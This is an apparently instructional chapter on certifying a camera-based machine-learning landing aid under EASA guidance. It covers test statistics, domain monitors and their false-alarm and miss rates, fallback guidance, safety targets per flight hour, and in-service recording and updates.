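Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible failure rate, which makes it loose when failures are rare. An exact calculation for 55 failures in 10,000 gives a much narrower range of about 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. However, it relies on the same assumption about the distribution, so this range is even further from the true failure rate at the hazy airfield.

The images also have to be independent. If the 10,000 images came from 100 approaches, and the network either succeeded on every image in an approach or failed on every one, the effective number of tests would be 100 and the margin 14 percentage points. For the three test images of lightning strikes in the MLEAP project, the margin would be 78 percentage points. A margin of 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.8 million independent images.

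#### Bounds that use the training data

The developer cannot apply the inequality in this form to the training images, because the learning algorithm selected the network for its low error on them. Other formulas, called generalisation bounds, give an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. Many of these bounds must account for every model the algorithm could have produced, so they tend to grow with the size of the network. EASA's objective LM-04 concerns guarantees of this kind.

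The MLEAP Consortium calculated four such bounds for each of its three aviation cases.

| Model | Trainable parameters | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Detection of dents in images | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Speech recognition | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |

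A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 15 provides no information. The consortium estimates that useful bounds for the two larger models would require more than a billion training examples. The landing aid's network also works on images and would probably have millions of parameters, so its developer should expect to rely on independent test data instead.

The small bounds for ACAS Xu are more useful, but they apply to the average error in the costs that the network assigns to each manoeuvre. The drone carries out the manoeuvre with the lowest cost, and the two lowest may differ by only 1 per cent, so a very small error can change the advice. The average is also taken over table entries that were not chosen to match real traffic, so a low average error does not show how often the advice would be wrong in actual encounters.

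## Detecting that an input has left the domain

The landing aid's test results apply only while the images in flight resemble the test images, and the network gives no warning when they no longer do. The system therefore needs a domain monitor, a function that checks during operation whether the inputs are still inside the domain.

### Range, distribution, performance and confidence

Under objective DA-02, EASA expects the operational requirements for the ML constituent to cover monitoring the constituent ODD, monitoring performance, detecting out-of-distribution inputs and recording data. Under objectives EXP-05 to EXP-07, EASA expects the applicant to build the monitoring into the AI-based system.

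| What to monitor | Objective | Example for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the inputs | EXP-05 | Average brightness is between 40 and 215 |
| Distribution of the inputs | EXP-05 | About 2 per cent of approaches are hazy |
| Performance of the outputs | EXP-06 | Each corner is within 5 pixels of its true position |
| Confidence in the outputs | EXP-07 | The estimated uncertainty of each corner is below 2 pixels |

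An applicant can't meet EXP-06 literally during an approach, because the true corner positions are unknown in flight, and has to use substitutes, such as checking whether the four corners could belong to a real runway. Confidence is easier to obtain. Under EXP-04, the system should indicate the level of confidence in the constituent's output, based on measurements or on an estimate of the uncertainty. But a network can give a wrong output with high confidence, so checking confidence can't replace checking performance.

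A single image can be enough to detect a value outside its specified range, but detecting a change in distribution takes many inputs. If 2 per cent of approaches are normally hazy, the chance of three or more hazy ones in five is about 1 in 13,000, so a move to an airfield where 60 per cent are hazy would be detectable within days. An increase from 2 to 4 per cent is much harder to detect. A standard test would usually detect it over 500 approaches, as the expected number of hazy ones rises from 10 to 20, but an aeroplane that flies two approaches a day would take eight months to complete that many.

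A fleet of 50 aeroplanes would need five days. Detecting slow changes is therefore a task for engineers who pool recorded data on the ground, and EASA cites evaluating such drift as an example of the applicant's continuous safety assessment.

Machine-learning researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution detection" for tests that flag a single image if it is unlike nearly all the training images. These tests would not detect the move to the hazy airfield if the training data included some haze, because each new image would be similar to images already in that data.

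### Checks on measured parameters

The simplest monitor reads a sensor, converts the reading into the units of the ODD and compares it with the limits. For the landing aid, the monitor gets the distance to the runway from satellite navigation and a runway database, calculates the glide path angle from that distance and the altitude, and takes the visibility from the airfield's report. It has to check together any limits that depend on each other, such as those on visibility and distance.

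*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how to generate such checks automatically from a written ODD. An engineer enters the parameters and limits in a modelling tool, which exports them as a text file. A script turns each limit into a rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. The engineer then matches each parameter by hand to a column in the aircraft's log.

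The last step needs care because the ODD for their drone allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 m above the ground, but the log recorded altitude in millimetres above sea level. The published rules set the limits at 200 and 230 m, which fits ground about 180 m above sea level. At an airfield 100 m lower, the same rules would reject every permitted altitude. The team ran the monitor on logs from real drone flights and from simulated airliner flights in which a script pushed the aircraft past its limits. The monitor reported violations, but the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Torens and Gupta were still developing the approach in November 2025.

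A comparison between two numbers is easy to verify, so most errors come from the sensors. Suppose the landing aid's altitude reading is 10 m too high. At 5 km from the touchdown point, this changes the calculated glide path by only 0.1 degrees. At 300 m from touchdown, an aeroplane on a perfect 3.0-degree path appears to be at 4.9 degrees, which is above the 4.5-degree limit, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

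Torens and colleagues give cloudiness and urban surroundings as examples of parameters that have no sensor, and suggest getting weather information from outside the aircraft. But for the landing aid, the visibility report may be half an hour old, and a fog bank can drift across the approach in that time. If a sensor fails, the monitor can no longer determine whether the aircraft is in the domain, and Torens and colleagues conclude that the ML component is then not safe to use.

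*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), by a second team at the German Aerospace Center, measured how much range checks can help. The team flew a drone equipped with a network for detecting people on a landing pad, using mannequins in place of people. On 587 labelled images from all the flights, 74 per cent of the network's detections were correct and it found 51 per cent of the mannequins. Among those images inside the ODD, the figures were 96 and 87 per cent.

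The improvement is large partly because six of the twelve flights were designed to break a limit, for example by flying at 80 m when the limit was 50 m or by tilting the camera 45 degrees. An operator who rarely left the domain would gain much less.

### Parameters estimated from the image

No separate sensor measures brightness or blur, so a program has to calculate them from the image. In the drone experiment, the program converted each image to shades of grey and used the average pixel value as its brightness. To measure edges, it applied a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness and calculated the share of pixels with a strong response. It also calculated saturation (the strength of the colours) and used entropy as a substitute for contrast.

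For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 on flights inside the ODD, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two sets of images perfectly.

That result doesn't apply directly to the landing aid. Three layers of tape are a severe fault, whereas the aid has to distinguish an edge spread over 3 pixels from one spread over 4. The edge measure also depends on the scene, because a sharp photo of a runway beside the sea contains fewer edges than one of a runway beside a town. The developer could measure the runway's own edges instead, but the program would first have to find the runway.

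Visibility is harder still. With the formula for uniform haze used earlier, a runway at distance d keeps a share 0.05^(d/V) of its contrast in visibility V. If C is the contrast in the image and C₀ the contrast without haze, then

V = d × ln 0.05 / ln(C/C₀)

Suppose the runway is 3 km away, its contrast without haze should be 0.40, and its contrast in the image is 0.13. The estimated visibility is 8.0 km, which is at the limit. If the asphalt is worn and its contrast without haze is actually 0.30, the real visibility is 10.7 km. The program can't distinguish a pale runway in clear air from a dark one in haze unless it has data on that runway's contrast.

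The limits for such properties can be fixed in advance or taken from the training images. Torens and colleagues fitted a curve to the training values of each property and looked for the extremes where there were too few training examples. They also looked for unusual combinations, such as a brightness and a saturation that are each ordinary but never occurred together in training. For this they used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average while accounting for how the properties vary together.

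### Learned discriminators

Four properties describe very little of what an image shows. EASA and Daedalean therefore also considered a "distribution discriminator", which learns to tell familiar data from unfamiliar data. Their 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, requires it to give a high probability for data known to be in distribution and a low one for data known to be outside. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up from a project that ended in 2021, describes the discriminator as more powerful than a list of parameters and less subject to human bias, but harder to interpret.

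For single images, the two conditions become two error rates: the share of familiar images the discriminator rejects and the share of unfamiliar images it accepts. A developer could build a discriminator for the landing aid as follows.

1. Collect images from the whole constituent ODD.
2. Train a program to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, called features.
3. Learn which regions of the feature space the images occupy.
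4. Set the threshold on separate images from inside the domain, so that the discriminator rejects only a chosen share of them.
5. Measure how many images from outside the domain it accepts.
6. In flight, calculate the features of each new image and compare them with the threshold.

The reduction in step 2 is necessary because many statistical methods fail when the data have as many dimensions as an image has pixels, but it also makes the test one-sided. Cima and colleagues show that if the features have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but images with the wrong distribution can still have features with the right one. If the only features were brightness and blur, for example, photographs of snow-covered runways could have the same feature distribution as photographs of dry ones. The result of any such test is evidence for or against a match, not a definite answer.

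Other learned monitors use the features that the network calculates. One kind, the box monitor, records the internal values behind each correct detection in the training data, sorts them into groups and stores the lowest and highest values in each group as a box. In flight, it rejects any detection whose values fall outside every box. This needs little computing power, but it tests whether the network is behaving as it usually does when it is right and does not directly test whether the image is in the domain.

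### Checking the runway's geometry

The landing aid's output can be checked against the known size and shape of the runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal. A network predicts the position of each runway corner in the image, with an uncertainty for each. The program then calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four predicted corners, works out where the corners should appear from there, and compares the results with the predictions.

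Four corners supply eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude take up six unknowns, so two pieces of information are left over for the check. The program divides each remaining difference by its predicted uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. If the uncertainties are right and the errors are independent, the sum exceeds a threshold t with probability exp(−t/2). For a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per image, t is 13.8. (The printed pseudocode appears to reverse the final comparison, so a programmer should follow the text.)

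The team tested the method on a fault in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position fits a runway that much shorter than the real one, and the sums for faulty and normal images were clearly separate. The paper gives no detection rates for errors that are smaller or harder to detect.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the predicted uncertainties. Valentin and colleagues found that theirs were slightly too small and needed to be about 20 per cent larger. Without that correction, the sums are 1.44 times too large, and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold rises from 0.001 to about 0.008. They also warn that the network may be very confident and badly wrong on out-of-distribution images, so they check the geometry rather than rely on the uncertainty alone.

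### How well monitors work on runway images

The most informative experiment so far is in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The researchers trained a runway detector on simulated images and tested three monitors on another 2,212 simulated images. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone, the second checked brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, and the third was a box monitor. The detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images, under a strict rule for how closely its bounding box had to match the runway.

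The paper gives its results as shares of all images. The next table converts them into rates for wrong and correct outputs.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

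Together, the monitors rejected about half of the errors, but also 39 per cent of the correct outputs. Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate at 20.2 per cent, and the first two monitors did little better (last column). The paper describes the loss of availability as too great for safety-critical use.

However, the cone check used the exact recorded positions, so every image it rejected was outside the cone. The detector handled most of those images correctly and made 77 per cent of its errors inside the cone. A monitor can therefore detect domain exit perfectly and still predict errors poorly. An applicant who reports a "detection rate" has to specify whether it refers to domain exits or errors.

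In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the same images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness, without changing the recorded positions. This could not change the cone check's result, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table gives the results for five of the fifteen conditions, again converted into rates.

| Condition | Detector wrong | Image properties: wrong / correct outputs rejected | Box monitor: wrong / correct outputs rejected |
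|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The check on image properties rejected every image with heavy noise or defocus blur, as a domain monitor should. It also rejected nearly every image with heavy fog, although the detector was still right on 71 per cent of the heavy-fog images. Those rejections are acceptable for an aid whose domain excludes fog. Medium frosted blur is worrying because it nearly doubled the detector's error rate and both monitors missed about five in six errors.

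### False alarms over a whole approach

At 10 images a second, a five-minute approach produces 3,000 images, so a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per image gives an average of three false alarms per approach. If the false alarms are independent, 95 per cent of approaches have at least one. At 90 knots the landing aid is in use for 102 seconds, which gives an average of about one false alarm per approach. For one in a hundred five-minute approaches to have a false alarm, the rate per image would have to be about 0.000003.

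Thresholds taken from training data can reject more images than expected. The paper on the runway experiment gives 1 per cent as an example of a cut-off for each image property. With four properties, and even with a cut-off at both ends of each, such a monitor should reject at most 8 per cent of images that resemble the training data. The monitor in the experiment rejected 19 per cent of the undegraded test images, probably because they showed 79 unfamiliar runways, while the training images showed only 22 runways.

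Frequent false alarms also make the true ones less credible. Suppose something blurs the lens too much on one approach in 200, as in the earlier example, and the monitor always detects it. If the monitor also gives a false alarm on one approach in 100, two out of three alarms are false. If it gives three false alarms on every approach, 600 out of 601 alarms are false, and pilots will soon ignore the warning.

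#### Averaging over time

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to combine measurements from several images. Suppose the lens is clean, the true blur is 2 pixels, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels. A single measurement exceeds the 3-pixel limit 2.3 per cent of the time. The average of nine independent measurements has a standard deviation of 0.17 pixels, so it exceeds the limit about once in a billion times.

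Averaging delays the alarm, and the delay is longer for smaller faults. If spray raises the blur from 2 to 7 pixels, the average of the last nine images passes the limit after two images, or 0.2 seconds. If the blur rises only to 3.5 pixels, the average takes seven images to pass it. A disturbance that lasts for one or two images may never raise an alarm, which is acceptable for a passing insect but not if the network produced a dangerous output during the disturbance.

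Real errors are correlated, because images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If a reflection on wet asphalt triggers the monitor once, it will probably do so again in the next image. Suppose the rate is still 0.001 per image, but each false alarm continues into the next image with a probability of 0.9. A five-minute approach still has three false alarms on average, but they come in bursts with an average length of ten images, so there are 0.3 bursts per approach. If the monitor issues an alert only after three alarms in a row, 81 per cent of the bursts still cause one. With independent errors, the same rule would almost eliminate false alerts. Reducing them to about one in 70 approaches requires 30 alarms in a row, or 3 seconds.

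During a 3-second delay at 90 knots, the aeroplane flies 139 m and descends about 7 m on a 3-degree path. This hardly matters 5 km from touchdown, but at 300 m the aeroplane is only 16 m up, and the pilot would follow false guidance for nearly half the remaining distance. The developer could use a shorter delay near the ground and accept more false alarms there.

An early warning can recover some of the time. The drone's rules in the 2024 work had warning limits at 25 and 45 m, inside the true limits of 20 and 50 m, so a drone descending at 2 m per second would get 2.5 seconds' notice. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes a learned monitor that uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its domain. Prediction suits gradual changes such as fading light, but it would be little help against sudden ones such as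 spray on the lens.

### Inputs that defeat the monitor

Checks on listed parameters cannot detect a new condition that isn't on the list. A learned discriminator may also miss one. For example, it will reject an input showing a snow-covered runway only if its features happen to respond to snow.

The discriminator is trained on data, so it has a domain of its own. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen and colleagues leave out neural detectors because, they argue, such a detector would need another ODD. By that argument, every monitor would need another monitor, without end. In practice, a developer can stop at simple rules that engineers can verify completely, such as a brightness check that runs before the discriminator. The assurance level is a more immediate obstacle. Training a discriminator without labels is unsupervised learning,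 which EASA currently accepts only up to level D, and the landing aid may need level C.

The monitor and the network may also fail on the same input. In heavy noise, for example, the box monitor rejected 46 per cent of the correct outputs but only 6 per cent of the wrong ones. This is probably because it checks the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway altogether. More generally, a monitor that relies on the network's own features is prone to the same confusions. Cima and colleagues show how an aircraft detector, trained on helicopters with a cone-like part under the rotor, mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The features behind that mistake might look normal for a helicopter.

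The geometric check has a similar limitation. Valentin and colleagues point out that if the errors of all the corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can still fit a real runway exactly, so the check detects no error. This could happen if the network located the corners of a parallel runway of the same size.

One response is to combine monitors that work in different ways. In the runway experiment, the three monitors rejected errors on 4.6, 4.1 and 4.0 per cent of all images when used separately, and on 9.7 per cent when used together. The combined figure would have been 12.7 per cent if they had never rejected the same error. The monitors therefore mostly rejected different errors, but their false alarms added up in much the same way. The hardware also has to be independent. In the drone tests, the network and its monitors shared one computer, and the researchers note that certification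 would require separate hardware.

Using different sensors is the stronger solution, because spray on a lens doesn't affect a satellite receiver. The landing aid could use satellite navigation to calculate where the runway corners should appear, then compare them with the network's output. This would immediately reveal if the network had chosen a parallel runway. But a sideways position error of 10 m shifts the calculated corners by about 3 pixels at 5 km and by more than 50 pixels at 0.3 km. The comparison is therefore least precise close to the ground, where false guidance is most dangerous. A receiver accurate enough to check the corners there could guide the pilot without the camera.

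## Keeping the system safe outside the domain

A domain monitor only detects that the system has left its domain, so something else must then guide the aeroplane or warn the pilot. EASA covers this in anticipated means of compliance SA-01-3, part of the safety assessment. Besides monitoring, EASA expects functions that let the ML constituent keep delivering its intended behaviour outside the constituent ODD, and functions that keep the operation safe outside the system OD.

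The response depends on which domain the aeroplane has left. If conditions are outside the constituent ODD but inside the system OD, another source has to replace the network, because the applicant has declared that the system works there. Outside the system OD, EASA accepts that the system cannot perform its intended function, so monitoring, alerts and procedures have to keep the operation safe.

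### Haze, fog and spray

Suppose the landing aid's ConOps specifies guidance on every permitted approach, in visibility down to 5 km. The network's domain covers only visibility of 8 km or more, so the applicant adds a conventional fallback, which calculates the approach path from a satellite receiver and a runway database. This receiver is separate from the one the monitor uses, because a single fault in a shared receiver could disable both the monitor and the fallback.

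In 6 km visibility, the display shows the satellite guidance instead of the network's. As with the monitor's altitude reading, a height error of 10 m matters little at 5 km from touchdown, but it shifts the displayed path by 0.6 degrees at 1 km, and by more as the aircraft gets closer. The applicant therefore ends satellite guidance at 1 km, and the pilot finishes the approach by eye. The fallback counts as intended behaviour only if the system requirements allow for this lower accuracy and earlier end.

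Read strictly, SA-01-3 puts this fallback inside the ML constituent, but EASA's introduction to it also allows the surrounding system to take over from the model. The second arrangement has an advantage, because EASA allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside the constituent.

Suppose the aeroplane meets a fog bank 3 km from the runway and visibility falls to 3 km. The satellite guidance still works, but the conditions are outside the system OD, which limits visibility because the pilot must be able to finish the landing by eye. The system removes the guidance and alerts the pilot, who goes around, climbing away to try again or land elsewhere.

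If the monitor takes 3 seconds to raise an alert, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and the aeroplane takes 2 seconds to stop descending, the aeroplane flies 370 m at 90 knots and loses 19 m of height. If the problem starts 300 m from touchdown, where the aeroplane is only 16 m up, the alert would come too late. The ConOps could require the pilot to have the runway in sight at a height of 60 m, about 1.1 km from touchdown, and to go around without waiting for an alert if it is not.

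Under objective EXP-18, EASA expects the pilot's training and instructions to include procedures for the monitor's possible outputs. Under EXP-19, the pilot should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act. The two exits need different signals. A small label can show that the guidance now comes from the satellite receiver, while the fog bank should trigger a warning light and a sound. If every change of source set off the same warning, pilots would hear it on every hazy approach and might react too slowly in fog.

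When spray on the lens causes 7 pixels of blur in 12 km visibility, the system leaves only the constituent ODD, and the satellite guidance takes over. A fallback that searched the camera image for straight runway edges would be useless because it would receive the same blurred image. EASA warns of this problem where designers duplicate a function for reliability, and asks for evidence that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

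The system also has to distinguish these cases, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong. If the program cannot find the runway in the image, it cannot estimate visibility from the runway's contrast, and the airfield's last report may predate the fog. It is cautious to treat an unexplained loss of the runway as an exit from the system OD, but this causes an unnecessary go-around whenever the monitor fails to identify spray as the cause.

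### Returning to the domain

As the spray dries, the image returns to the constituent ODD. If the true blur stays at the 3-pixel limit for a while and each measurement has a random error, half of the measurements will be above the limit. At 10 images a second, a system that followed each measurement would change its source of guidance about five times a second. Averaging over nine images reduces this only to about 1.5 times a second.

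Each change can also move the displayed path. At 2 km from touchdown, a 10 m height error in the satellite guidance amounts to 0.3 degrees, so the indication could jump back and forth by that amount while the aeroplane flew steadily.

The usual remedy is to use different limits for stopping and resuming the network's guidance. The system could stop using the guidance when the average blur exceeds 3 pixels, and resume only after the average has stayed below 2.5 pixels for 3 seconds. But once the guidance is off, a steady blur of 2.7 pixels keeps it off, even though the image is inside the domain.

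An even simpler rule would be to keep using the satellite guidance for the rest of the approach. At 90 knots, the network guides the pilot for at most 102 seconds, so the pilot would lose little guidance but would have none in the last kilometre. SA-01-3 doesn't cover the return to the domain, so the applicant has to choose a rule and test it with pilots.

### Exit rates and safety targets

EASA adds the effects of inputs outside either domain to the usual safety assessment. Engineers can roughly estimate how often exits from the domain lead to a hazard by multiplying the rate of exits by the share the monitor misses and by the share of missed exits that cause the hazard. Here, the hazard is false guidance that the pilot follows.

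Suppose the aeroplane meets an unreported fog bank 0.001 times per flight hour, the monitor misses 1 per cent of these exits, and 10 per cent of the missed ones cause the hazard. The result is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million per flight hour.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the severity of the hazard. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the principle of AMC 25.1309, the advisory material to CS 25.1309, as an inverse relationship between probability and severity. The quantitative targets in AMC 25.1309 are average probabilities per flight hour.

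| Severity of the failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | Well within the target |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | Within the target by a factor of 10 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 10 times too high |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 times too high |

According to the training company Sassofia (2024), the last target is for failures that nobody expects in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. These targets are for large aeroplanes, and those for small ones are easier to meet. Still, the invented rate would suit a function whose failure is classed as major. That class corresponds to level C, the highest level EASA currently accepts for machine learning on aircraft.

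Other exits from the domain add to the total. Spray blurs the lens too much on one approach in 200. With one approach per flight hour and the same shares as before, that adds five in a million per flight hour. A training aeroplane that flies six approaches an hour would reach 30 in a million from spray alone, three times the limit for a major failure.

Novelties can matter more than either. Suppose the aeroplane approaches a snow-covered runway once in 10,000 flight hours and neither domain has a parameter for snow. If the monitor misses all of these approaches and 10 per cent of them cause the hazard, the hazard occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. Snow is a tenth as common as fog in this example but contributes ten times as much risk, because the monitor doesn't detect it. A calculation based only on the listed parameters would leave out this risk.

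The developer also needs evidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of exits. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 exits without a miss. At 0.001 exits per hour, observing that many in normal operation would take about 300,000 flight hours. The developer could produce exits deliberately, for example by spraying the lens, but would then have to show that artificial spray is as hard to detect as real spray.

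#### Why the probabilities are hard to combine

In a footnote, EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analyses is challenging and needs further investigation. In conventional assessments, engineers usually estimate how often hardware fails at random, but assign no failure rate to software and rely on development assurance instead. A trained model has a measured error rate, but it is an average over images, whereas the safety targets are per flight hour.

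The landing aid's network fails on 0.55 per cent of images and processes about 1,020 images on a full approach. If the failures are independent, 99.6 per cent of approaches contain at least one failure. If the network gets either all the images in an approach right or all of them wrong, only 0.55 per cent of approaches are affected. The same failure rate per image can therefore produce failure rates per approach that differ by a factor of about 180. To choose between them, the developer has to study how errors persist from one image to the next.

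At one approach per flight hour, even the lower rate is 550 times the limit for a major failure. Most of the risk may therefore come from errors inside the domain. The geometric check, averaging over time and the pilot's view have to prevent nearly all of these errors from causing harm. EASA wants applicants to calculate how processing the model's output changes the failure probabilities. Where an assessment needs numbers, EASA expects the performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs.

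The calculation is still worth doing despite the uncertainty. EASA points out that failure rates for ordinary components can be imprecise too, and that engineers are already expected to allow for this under existing guidance. The calculation is most useful for comparing designs and finding which assumption matters most. It is much weaker as proof that a system meets a target of one in 10 million.

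### How much to leave to the fallback

A narrow constituent ODD is easier to assure. If the landing aid's developer raised the minimum visibility from 8 to 10 km, it would no longer need the 900 of its 1,800 test approaches that are flown in haze, saving 150 hours of flying. The network's failure rate would also fall from 0.55 to 0.5 per cent.

The satellite guidance would then be needed more often. Suppose 2 per cent of approaches take place in visibility of 5 to 8 km and another 2 per cent in 8 to 10 km. Including spray, the fallback is now needed on about 25 approaches in 1,000, and the higher limit would raise this to 45. If the fallback is unavailable on one approach in 1,000, the pilot would lose all guidance on 45 approaches in a million instead of 25. Raising the limit would slightly improve the network's measured reliability but nearly double the use of the fallback, so the applicant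 should assess both together.

An objection to the whole design is that, if the fallback is good enough to guide the pilot whenever the network cannot, the applicant could use it all the time and leave out the network, along with its data sets, monitors and tests.

The objection is correct for some systems. The networks in PYCASX, the collision-avoidance program, replace tables that need too much memory. A fallback that kept the complete tables on board would need the same memory, which would defeat the purpose of the networks. Similarly, if a satellite receiver could guide the landing aid's pilot accurately down to 300 m from touchdown on every permitted runway, there would be little reason to use the camera.

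A fallback often has to meet a lower standard than the system it replaces. It may be less accurate, or may only have to end the operation safely. If the camera system misplaces a runway corner by 5 pixels, the error is about 0.15 degrees, or 2.6 m at 1 km, before the path calculation adds its own errors. The satellite height can be wrong by 10 m at any distance. The camera is therefore more useful in the last kilometre, where the satellite guidance stops. In EUROCONTROL's trajectory prediction, air traffic managers could use the older calculation for a flight from an unfamiliar airport and still benefit from the network on other flights.

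A camera can also work when satellite signals fail. The landing aid as designed cannot take advantage of this, because its monitor needs the satellite-based distance to check the domain. An applicant who wants to claim this benefit has to give the monitor another source of distance.

Under EASA's objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02, a backup can also reduce the risk that remains when an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives on learning assurance or explainability. The applicant may monitor the output and switch to a conventional system, and may also let the pilot switch off the machine-learning function so that wrong outputs are not a distraction. The satellite source could serve this purpose as well as covering domain exits. But EASA does not let such a backup compensate for an incomplete safety assessment.

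### After the flight

Even when the system leaves its domain safely, the exit provides information about the domain. EASA wants the monitor's results recorded (objective EXP-08) and expects the applicant to provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). Recording should start no later than the system does and continue for as long as the system operates.

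For the approach with spray, the record should include when the blur passed 3 pixels, how far it rose, the network's outputs before and during the exit from the domain, when satellite guidance took over, and what the pilot saw on the display. An engineer can use this sequence to tell a late alarm from a late switch to satellite guidance.

Storage limits how many images the aid can keep. At one byte per pixel, each image takes 3 megabytes, so a full approach produces about 3 gigabytes. The developer might store the monitor's measurements for every image but keep only the images from the 10 seconds around each alarm, which takes 300 megabytes. However, an approach to a snow-covered runway might raise no alarm and therefore leave no images. The aid should also keep a few images from every approach, for example one from each distance interval.

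Accident investigators need a fuller record, and EASA expects it to let them reconstruct the exact sequence of inputs and outputs. EASA also expects an airborne system to store this record in memory that can survive a crash. The aid could keep all the images from the latest approach in that memory and overwrite them on the next one. EASA notes that a dedicated recorder is often preferable to one built into the AI-based system.

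#### Finding a change in service

Objectives SA-02 and SA-03 cover continuous safety assessment, in which the applicant checks in service that the assumptions made during design still hold. The applicant chooses in advance which data to record, what to measure and over what period, and which value triggers an investigation. For aircraft, EASA suggests using the approach for candidate certification maintenance requirements, which are periodic checks that a safety assessment may depend on.

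For the landing aid, one such assumption is that spray or insects blur the lens too much on one approach in 200. A fleet of 50 aeroplanes, each flying two approaches a day, completes 3,000 approaches in 30 days and should have about 15 of these exits. Suppose the applicant investigates any month with 25 or more. If exits are independent, the chance of an investigation in a given month is about 1 per cent when the rate is unchanged and 84 per cent when it has doubled.

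Investigators have to find the cause before anyone changes the domain. If most of the exits come from aeroplanes based near the sea, salt on the lens may be the cause, and cleaning the lens before each flight may be enough. Raising the blur limit would reduce recorded exits but let the network guide pilots from worse images.

Some findings need a faster response. Suppose the records show that the network misplaces the corners of snow-covered runways. European airworthiness rules already require potentially unsafe conditions to be investigated and reported, and the authority can order corrective action through an airworthiness directive. Within weeks, long before a retrained network was ready, a directive could forbid using the aid on snow-covered runways.

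#### Extending the domain

Haze is a better reason to revise the ODD. If the network could work in visibility down to 5 km, pilots would have its guidance in the last kilometre on hazy days. The developer needs images from those conditions. It can collect them without relying on the network by running the network in the background while the display shows the satellite guidance. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 allows for such "shadow operations" to gather real-world data.

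The earlier test plan required 300 approaches for each of three brightness intervals, so the new visibility range needs 900. The fleet flies 100 approaches a day, and two of them are in visibility of 5 to 8 km. Even if these were spread evenly over the three intervals, the test data alone would take 450 days to collect. The data would also have to come from airports that the developer had not used for training.

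After retraining, the developer repeats the tests, checks the converted model, updates both domains and the safety assessment, and applies for approval of the change. The aid cannot learn from each flight, because Issue 02 covers only models that stop learning before approval. EASA notes that classifying changes to approved AI designs may require new criteria. Until these exist, an applicant cannot be sure how much scrutiny a retrained network with the same architecture will need.

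*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) proposes adding an operations phase to EASA's W-shaped process, so that information from service leads to a new evaluation of the ML constituent. The idea comes from DevOps, in which software teams release frequent updates and learn from each one. The paper concedes that this flexible approach means giving up a fixed list of requirements, and that aircraft hardware cannot change as often as software.

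Frequent updates that reuse the same test data would also make the test results less reliable. If a team revises the network ten times and keeps the version that does best on the same 1,800 test approaches, it has used those approaches to select the network, so they no longer give an independent estimate of its performance. A yearly update with new test flights would therefore suit the landing aid better than a monthly one that reused the old tests.

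### When no pilot is on board

Alerts and procedures keep the landing aid safe outside the system OD only because a pilot can act on them. At Level 3, which EASA covers in proposed Issue 03, this person may be far away or absent. In EASA's example from Issue 02, an operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

The blog post reports two forms of oversight for these operations. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when alerted. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. Neither EASA's announcement of proposed Issue 03 nor the blog post gives a specific rule for when a system leaves its domain.

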